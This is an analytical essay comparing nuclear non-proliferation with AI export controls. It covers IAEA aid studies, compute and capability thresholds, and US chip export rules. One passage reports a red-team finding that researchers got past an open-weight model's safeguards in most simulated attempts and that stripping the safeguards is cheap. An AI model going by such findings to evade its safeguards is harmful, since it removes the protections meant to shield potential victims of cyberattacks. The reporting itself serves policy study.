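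Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own assistance by counting the projects each country had under way on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration, fuel manufacture and reactor operation, in each year from 1972 to 2000. In their model, raising the number of projects from the average of 0.7 to 4.1 increased a typical country's chance of having a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country resembling Iran in 2000, the same change added 12 percentage points. Once they included IAEA projects, agreements between pairs of countries no longer had a significant effect.

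Fuel-cycle work accounted for less than 6% of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, or about $6.6 million, so any danger lies in a small part of the programme. Brown and Kaplow quote a former inspector who said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons came from sources that IAEA projects had helped to develop. Uranium prospecting carries little weapons risk when a country buys its reactor fuel abroad, but Pakistan could enrich the uranium it found.

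This study is weakest on the direction of causation. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, and Brown and Kaplow accept that this probably explains part of the pattern. They also found that fuel-cycle projects tended to precede the start of a weapons programme by up to three years, although that result was only weakly significant. Even a three-year gap does not show that the projects led to the programme, since a leader can decide to keep the option of a bomb open long before the date historians give for the programme's start.

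Miller asked a different question, whether countries that generate nuclear power, or are building the reactors to do so, are more likely to seek weapons. Using data on every country from 1954 to 2000, he compared how often weapons programmes began in countries with and without power reactors. Multiplying his rates by the number of observations gives the number of cases behind them:

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
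|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with finished power reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without them. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with nuclear power were more than twice as likely to start one. The second result rests on four cases, one of which is Iran, whose reactor project had stalled during the war with Iraq when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the link is no longer close to statistical significance.

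Miller then controlled for wealth and industry, since countries with reactors tend to have more of both, and both make a bomb easier to build. On the broader measure, the odds of starting a weapons programme were still 1.4 times as high in countries with nuclear energy, but chance could easily account for a difference of that size. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, against three of the eight without. That small gap depends on how one classifies North Korea, which never had a working nuclear power station.

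A result based on so few cases cannot prove that nuclear power has no effect. A 40% increase in the odds would matter if it were real, and Miller acknowledges that his tests could easily miss it. His results are still evidence against the much stronger claim that power reactors are a usual route to the bomb. Twenty-eight countries had built, started or inherited power reactors by 2009 without ever pursuing nuclear weapons.

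### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree largely because they count different things as assistance. Fuhrmann counts agreements, but Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all sought nuclear weapons at some point, according to the coding Miller uses. Such countries can count as aid recipients in a study of agreements, but a study of power reactors treats them as having no energy programme.

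India shows the same problem within a single country. It was building power reactors in the 1960s, so Miller records it as acquiring the bomb with an energy programme. But the plutonium came from the research reactor at Trombay, a type his measure excludes. The exclusion is reasonable, since dozens of countries have research reactors and the policy debate is about power stations, but it means his reassuring result applies only to power stations, not to everything suppliers have sold as peaceful.

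Selection also affects the results, because suppliers do not choose recipients at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and fellow democracies. An ally with hostile neighbours may want both reactors and bombs, which would make aid look more harmful than it is. An ally protected by a nuclear power may feel no need for bombs, which would make aid look safer than it is. Suppliers may also refuse reactors to the countries they trust least. Miller finds only one case, Libya, in which outsiders prevented a power reactor this way, and Libya was already seeking weapons.

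Statistical controls can correct for threats and alliances that researchers can measure, but not for a leader's private intentions. In the 1940s Sweden planned its energy programme partly as a foundation for a bomb. It then came to depend on American heavy water and, later, American enriched fuel, both supplied with conditions. By the 1960s Swedish officials could see that a weapons programme would wreck their plans for electricity. Miller argues that this was one reason Sweden did not build a bomb.

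Miller thinks the same pressure explains why power programmes so seldom led to bombs. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported reactors and fuel has a lot to lose if suppliers cut it off. In 1977, when Washington demanded that Taiwan change its nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting said they had to accept. They expected nuclear plants to provide half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because Washington also threatened Taiwan's security and aid.

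Power programmes also attract attention. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 14.8% of weapons programmes in countries with reactors built or under construction, compared with 51.5% in other countries. Reactors seem to have made the analysts more suspicious, but their assessments were not much more accurate because they overestimated 48.1% of the programmes in countries with reactors. The United States was also more than three times as likely to impose sanctions in a given year on a weapons-seeking country if it had an energy programme.

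Dependence on suppliers restrains a government only if the suppliers are willing to use it as leverage. France built reactors that produced both electricity and plutonium for bombs, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities. American companies have since lost much of the reactor market, so the United States now has less to withhold.

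Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right. Training, research reactors and uranium work give a country skills and equipment that it keeps if the supplier leaves, while a power station that runs on imported fuel provides electricity that the country can lose if the supplier cuts off the fuel. Such a station comes much closer to the separable benefit that the NPT bargain assumed, as long as the customer neither enriches nor reprocesses. That separation has lasted because suppliers kept control of the fuel and sometimes threatened to withhold it.

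### Explosions as a service

Peaceful nuclear explosions had no dividing line like the one between the reactor and the fuel plant. India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion, borrowing an idea that the United States and the Soviet Union had promoted. American engineers tested nuclear digging in Project Plowshare. In 1962 they exploded a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert, moving about 12 million tons of earth and leaving a crater about 390 metres wide. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred explosions for civilian purposes, including creating a reservoir, stimulating oil and gas fields and putting out fires at gas wells.

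Designers could reduce the fallout from a nuclear explosive intended for civilian use, but it was still a bomb. Suppliers could not offer it in a grade unsuitable for weapons, as they can with reactor fuel.

Article V therefore left the device with the supplier. A nuclear-weapon state would bring the explosive to the site, place and fire it, and take its equipment home. The customer would get a canal or a harbour without ever holding the device, much as a customer with hosted access to an AI model gets its answers without holding its weights. The treaty also required suppliers to offer the service without discrimination and to charge as little as possible for the device.

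The treaty called for negotiations on a special agreement to govern the peaceful nuclear explosion service, which would work through an international body with adequate representation of non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA drew up guidelines for observing the explosions, but governments never concluded the agreement. No government applied for the service, and Sokolski notes that none offered it.

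The cost of cleaning up fallout was the main reason, but not the only one. American companies that used nuclear explosions to release natural gas could not sell the gas because it was radioactive. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere also prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where it took place. Blasting a canal would probably have done that in most places where people wanted one.

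India's test then discredited the idea politically. Sokolski says that other governments strongly suspected India and Russia of using Article V as a cover for weapons tests. The suspicion was reasonable, but Article V was poor cover for either country, because India had not joined the treaty and the Soviet Union already had the right to possess nuclear weapons. The test did more damage by showing that outsiders could not tell a peaceful explosion from a military one, even afterward. In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose. It has not entered into force, but the NPT parties agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it.

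The service was not worth buying, so Article V never tested whether customers would trust a supplier that kept the device. It also never tested the promise not to discriminate, because no supplier had to decide whether to refuse a customer it disliked.

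## Why AI chips have no weapons-grade level

A supplier of reactor fuel can write a percentage of uranium-235 into the contract, and an inspector can measure it. Critics of chip controls argue that nobody can set a similar figure for AI, because the same products serve civilian and military customers at every level of performance.

### The critics' case

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies need physical inputs that few suppliers can provide, but see few other important similarities. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. They argue that AI has no "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and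 a service that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation.

Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear technology can be separated. They say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, although several countries have used it to make reactor fuel. Their contrast between nuclear technology and AI works well for nuclear fuel but badly for the plants, and a chip is more like a plant because its owner decides what it produces. However, an inspector can sample the gas in an enrichment plant to find out how enriched it is, while a chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model is reading X-rays or satellite photographs of an airfield.

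*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. It also argues that it is hard to keep others from getting AI's inputs. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, but people can copy algorithms and trained models without limit. Chips are easier to control because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones. However, smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own.

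Finally, the AI Frontiers commentary argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, as engines and aircraft carriers did. If military value rises smoothly with performance, a product just below a performance limit is almost as useful to an army as one just above it. The commentary allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. In that case there would be a threshold worth guarding, though nobody knows where it is.

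The argument about exclusion is weaker, because a supplier that cannot keep a technology from a rival forever may still delay the rival's access to it. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls have this effect.

### Armed forces on commercial models

The American and Chinese armed forces have both turned to the AI models that businesses use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. It then added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

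Much of this is presumably office work, but commercial models also run on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes their use in Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders analyse intelligence and find targets. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all of the Maven work, and about 90% of its classified work overall, to other companies' models.

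Emil Michael, the official in charge, said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. He was defending the department's own decision, so his praise is weak evidence. But the Pentagon did replace one commercial model with others within months, which would have been much harder if Maven had needed one built for the military. Another official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the model to their email.

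The evidence from China consists mainly of purchasing notices and research papers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes military procurement records that two US House committees published in November. In January 2026 the Chinese military sought servers for a command system that could run two commercial model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, which is a practice network. Another notice that month asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. Airbnb told the committees that it used customised Qwen models for customer support.

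A notice shows what a buyer wanted, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek, but the research papers describe work that scientists had done. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with military links widely used distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In one paper from 2025, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could handle sensitive code inside a military network. The unit still found GPT-3.5 useful, although the model was about three years old by then.

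### Drawing the line at a single chip

The simplest measure for a regulator is the performance of a single chip, which American export rules express as total processing performance (TPP). The manufacturer publishes most of the necessary figures, and a laboratory can check them. A per-chip limit also spares many civilian products, because the processors in phones, cars and ordinary laptops are far slower than those in AI data centres.

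A data-centre chip's performance does not show whether its use will be civilian or military, since a bank and an air force may want the same model. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. If the limit is a quarter of the best chip's speed, four permitted chips can do roughly the work of one forbidden chip. The buyer pays for more electricity and networking, and loses some time while the chips exchange data. These drawbacks can be serious in a large cluster, so the limit does slow the buyer down. More reactor fuel cannot substitute for weapons-grade uranium in the same way, because adding fuel does not raise its enrichment.

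Some military systems need only slow chips. In a 2024 paper, researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, AsiaOne reports. The drone could analyse live video to support navigation and targeting even after losing contact with its operators. A limit on chip performance low enough to stop that would probably cover a large share of consumer electronics.

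### Drawing it at a cluster or training run

A regulator could instead count the chips in one place, or the total number of operations that go into training a model:

Operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × seconds

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and do useful work 40% of the time, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

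The total number of operations in a training run is a better measure than the speed of one chip, because splitting the work among slower chips does not reduce the total. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Barnett describes a scheme in which governments would ban training runs above a certain number of operations and move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centres. Most companies that use AI never train anything near that limit, so the ban would not affect their work.

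The scheme separates very large projects from small ones, but not civilian projects from military ones. The companies with the biggest clusters train models for the public, and armed forces then use those models. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. An army could therefore stay far below the limit and still use a model someone else trained above it.

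Inspection would be hardest at sensitive military sites, where Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let foreigners into data centres. Inspectors might then see every commercial cluster and miss the ones that worry them most. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each of them legal. Regulators could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce between clusters, though Barnett thinks a skilled adversary might evade the traffic checks.

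### Drawing it at what a model can do

The third option is to test the finished model. This measures the danger most directly, and governments have begun to do it. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the ExploitBench benchmark. The test gives a model a known software flaw and measures how often the model can build a complete attack that exploits the flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results as success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

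A success rate can measure a model's skill at building attacks, but defenders use that skill too, because a working attack proves that a flaw is serious. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The restriction separated users rather than models, since attackers could have used the same model to break into the software it helped to protect.

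That arrangement depended on Anthropic keeping the weights. Five months later the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities and open weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an American government institute also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

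Hatz and a co-author prefer limits on AI capabilities to limits on hardware. Under their "if-then commitments", developers could continue unless an evaluation found a dangerous capability that the parties had agreed on beforehand. Harmless models would face no restrictions, however much compute they used. Evaluations would have to identify any such capability before release, because nobody can recall published weights. Barnett adds that a developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other governments that no copy remained.

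Capability tests are also of little help in reviewing chip exports. An official deciding on a shipment has no model to test, because the customer has not trained one yet and may run many different models over the life of the hardware. The official has to judge the shipment by the number and speed of the chips instead.

### Why the thresholds drift

Limits on chips and training runs serve as substitutes for a limit on capability, and they become worse substitutes each year. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

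C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Researchers disagree widely about r. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, from Ho and colleagues' study of models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 or 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it combines the trends. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6, but it holds the data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

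Suppose that in late 2023 a regulator decided that training a model with some dangerous skill took 10,000 H100s for 100 days, and required a licence for any run of that size. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $48 million. Three years later, the same skill would need:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall over three years | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
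|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4× | 2,441 | $11.7 million |
| 3× | 27× | 370 | $1.8 million |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10 | $48,000 |
| 60× | 216,000× | less than 1 | $222 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could now train the model with a quarter of the chips and without a licence. At Epoch AI's rate, a small company could do it with a cluster that fits in a cupboard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware would cut the cost further, by a little over half in three years.

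The limit would also catch more and more harmless work. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the leading models would use 125 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and many ordinary commercial models would exceed a limit set to cover only the 2023 leaders. The regulator could raise the limit to spare those models, but models with the dangerous skill of 2023 would then fall even further below it. Lowering the limit to cover them again would bring in thousands more users.

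Critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, does not change over time like this. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium needs about 50 kg, as it did in 1945. Designers can manage with less by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a reflector, but they cannot change how uranium atoms split. Enrichment has become cheaper and easier to hide, because centrifuges use roughly one-fiftieth as much electricity as the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced. But a uranium bomb still requires highly enriched uranium, so inspectors still know what to look for.

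The last two rows of the table probably overstate what a small, isolated group could do. Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, which requires a larger model that someone has already trained. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute. The gains also seem to be smaller in small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and they attribute much of the rest to methods that help more as training runs grow. They extrapolated a long way from small experiments, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If they are right, the requirement should fall more slowly once it is low.

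### The case for a line at the frontier

Supporters of controls can accept that no threshold separates civilian from military AI and still want a threshold for the frontier, meaning the few most capable models and the huge clusters that train them. Much military AI would fall outside that threshold. For example, researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. No practical rule on large clusters would prevent that. But a drone that recognises ships is a modest improvement on existing weapons, and a government might reasonably tolerate it while trying to delay systems that could disable a country's power grid or help someone design a pathogen.

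The most dangerous capabilities may well appear first in the largest clusters. Mythos Preview came from a leading American company, and its limited release gave defenders five months to repair software before a comparable open model arrived. Large clusters also matter after training, because a few GPUs can run one copy of a model, but an attacker who wants to run thousands at once needs far more. Some models also become more capable when they spend longer on a problem. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a lot of this extra computing, only large clusters may be able to produce them, and regulators would already be watching those.

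Most civilian users could keep using AI under Barnett's scheme, which allows people to continue running existing models and to train small or narrow ones. A hospital, for example, could still use AI to read scans. These users' access to AI could also improve as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A firm without access to the newest model could therefore buy something close to last year's best at a small fraction of the original price.

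This is a strong reply to the claim that AI controls must sacrifice civilian benefits wholesale, but a weaker defence of controls aimed at particular countries. Barnett's limit would bind every government, including the one that proposed it, and would stop both commercial and military projects. An exporter that denies chips to a rival but keeps training larger models itself is using the same threshold to preserve a lead. The falling prices also help the rival's military as much as its civilian users.

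The head start may be short as well. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3, it was already on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese companies extracted from American models. China rejects such accusations. If the committee is right, stricter chip controls would not stop this extraction.

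Barnett's exemption for civilian users also requires that the models they already have not be catastrophically dangerous. Once a model that dangerous exists, regulators would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, including those in hospitals and ordinary businesses. GLM-5.3 may not meet Barnett's definition, but anyone can download it, and a limit on new training runs would not affect the copies already in use.

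## How export rules try to tell civilian from military computing

Export officials have to decide whether to allow chip shipments even though no threshold separates civilian from military use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to keep advanced chips from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, without unduly interfering with commercial trade. To do both, it has to distinguish between kinds of customers or uses. Since January 2025 it has tried three ways of doing so, based first on where the chips go, then on what the parties to a sale certify, and most recently on what a data centre's customers do with the chips.

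### Measuring one chip

All three rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

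Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts. The aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a shipment or data centre.

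TPP does not distinguish civilian from military use, and it is an incomplete measure even of performance. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same TPP as the H100 but moves data to and from memory about 40% faster. When a chip runs a model to answer users' questions, it often spends more time fetching the model's weights than calculating with them, so the H200 can serve more people. TPP is also a rate, so it does not reflect how long the chip runs.

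### Counting chips by country

The first of these rules restricted chips mainly by destination rather than by use. BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists the favoured group as the United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could get the most advanced chips without a licence if they met certification requirements. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, remained almost entirely cut off. Every other country, from India to Switzerland, had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027.

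Large companies could apply for more generous treatment. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes one authorisation that would have let approved American and allied companies build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Another would have let companies from most other countries build in specified places. The second authorisation had its own cumulative TPP limits, and a US government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, gave those shipments a separate code so that officials could count them.

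Small orders needed no licence. A recipient outside the embargoed countries could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, around 1,700 H100s, and these chips did not count towards the national quota.

Officials could have observed much of what this rule depended on. An export declaration gives the destination and the number of chips, from which they could have calculated the total computing power. But they would have had to infer whether the chips stayed where they were sent and whether the recipients were really separate companies. Thirty shell companies, each ordering up to the small-order limit, could have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's three-year quota.

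The rule did not distinguish between civilian and military use within a country. Norway was in the favoured group and Poland was not, so a Norwegian missile manufacturer would have had easier access to chips than a Polish hospital. The rule's defenders could reply that this distinction was unnecessary. If the largest clusters stayed in countries the United States trusted, a hospital elsewhere could manage within its country's quota of 50,000 chips, as long as ordinary demand did not outgrow it.

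Setting chip quotas by country is closer to the way the NPT sorts states than to the way inspectors sort uranium. A quota is a little like a significant quantity, since officials worry less about amounts below either one. But the 8 kg figure for plutonium comes from the physics of a bomb, while a country gains no particular new capability when it passes 50,000 chips.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

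### Controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also covered some finished models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run that large would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days if they did useful work 40% of the time. The developer would know from its own records how many operations it had used. An official with only the weights could count the parameters but would have to estimate the number of operations.

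Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed this control. A month earlier, China had published draft controls on frontier model weights as Announcement No. 48. Such controls could matter more in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies such as Zhipu publish the weights of very capable models, while the leading American companies generally keep theirs private.

Civilian and military users are especially hard to separate when model weights are published. A company selling a closed model can tell a licensing officer who the customer is, so the officer can approve a hospital and refuse an air force. Anyone can download published weights, so the officer can only allow or forbid publication.

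Nuclear accounting does not help here either. A plant that ships 10 kg of uranium has 10 kg less, and an inspector who finds a shortfall knows that something is wrong. When a model's weights leak, the developer still has all of them, so an inspector would find no shortfall.

### Certificates for the H200

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to license certain chips for China and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two performance ceilings. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second ceiling covers the kind of performance that TPP leaves out. The manufacturers' published figures give these approximate results:

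| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is less than half a percent above the TPP of the MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example of a chip that may qualify. The rule also requires chips to have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Both details suggest that officials set the ceiling to fit products already on sale, so it is unlikely to mark the point where military danger begins.

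Several other conditions protect the American lead in AI. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. If those customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India. The cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's computing capacity relative to America's but does not limit what China can do with that capacity.

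An independent American laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory checks the TPP, the memory and the speed of the connections between chips. This testing is the part of the rule closest to nuclear inspection. It can show that an exporter has not slipped faster chips into the shipment, but it ends before the buyer starts using the chips.

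The conditions that do concern military use depend mainly on what the parties report. The exporter certifies that existing controls on military users and uses do not prohibit the sale. The buyer must screen its own customers, limit what they can do with the chips over a network, and keep out unauthorised users. The application must list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there.

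BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certificates routinely. It expected only about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely. They can compare names with lists of known military suppliers and ask for contracts. Visiting a data centre in China is harder because it requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

Even if a certificate were truthful, the military could still benefit from the chips. A Chinese company could buy H200s, exclude every military customer, train a model and publish the weights. The Chinese armed forces could then download the model, even though the seller, the buyer and the laboratory had all kept their promises. Their procurement notices for DeepSeek and Qwen suggest they would want to.

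The conditions may still slow military work. An army that wants to train a model on secret data, or run thousands of copies of one, needs chips it controls. If civilian owners refuse to sell or rent to it, it has to use front companies or slower Chinese chips. Nobody can calculate how much this hinders the army without knowing how often the screening works.

The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on location. BIS can review a Beijing company's application case by case, but it still presumes that it will refuse the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. Many Chinese companies found it easier to rent computing power than to buy chips.

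### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could remotely use chips abroad that it could not have imported. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Only data crossed the border, so American controls did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from serving customers in China.

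BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that position. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release (2026), and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

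A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. BIS says the rule targets computing power that could train or run advanced models, which could help with weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage or disinformation.

The threshold avoids burdening small customers, but it is high enough to permit serious AI development. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. A customer with 760 such chips, just below the threshold, could train a comparable model in about five months, and better algorithms are reducing the computation required.

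A threshold based on TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 36 times as much computing as one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second customer is above the threshold.

Customers could try to get around the threshold by splitting their work among several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work over a network as a single system. This makes sense for training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. Inference is easier to divide, since five unconnected data centres could each run separate copies of a finished model on 700 H100s, for a total of 3,500, and the customer could direct its users to whichever was free.

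The rule also applies to later changes. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European banks and then rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Officials cannot learn of such a change by inspecting the shipment, so they depend on the operator to report it or on somebody else to notice.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries that BIS considers more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company buying chips to read hospital scans may therefore need a licence, while an American company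 building a much larger data centre next door does not. BIS uses nationality to judge whom it can trust, and it can usually check an American company's records more easily than a Malaysian one's, but a company's nationality doesn't show whether its computing is civilian.

### Finding the customer behind the account

To apply the November rule, an operator must first determine where its customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, is headquartered. BIS already used this test for physical shipments, and *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports its guidance that the license requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies in every country outside the United States.

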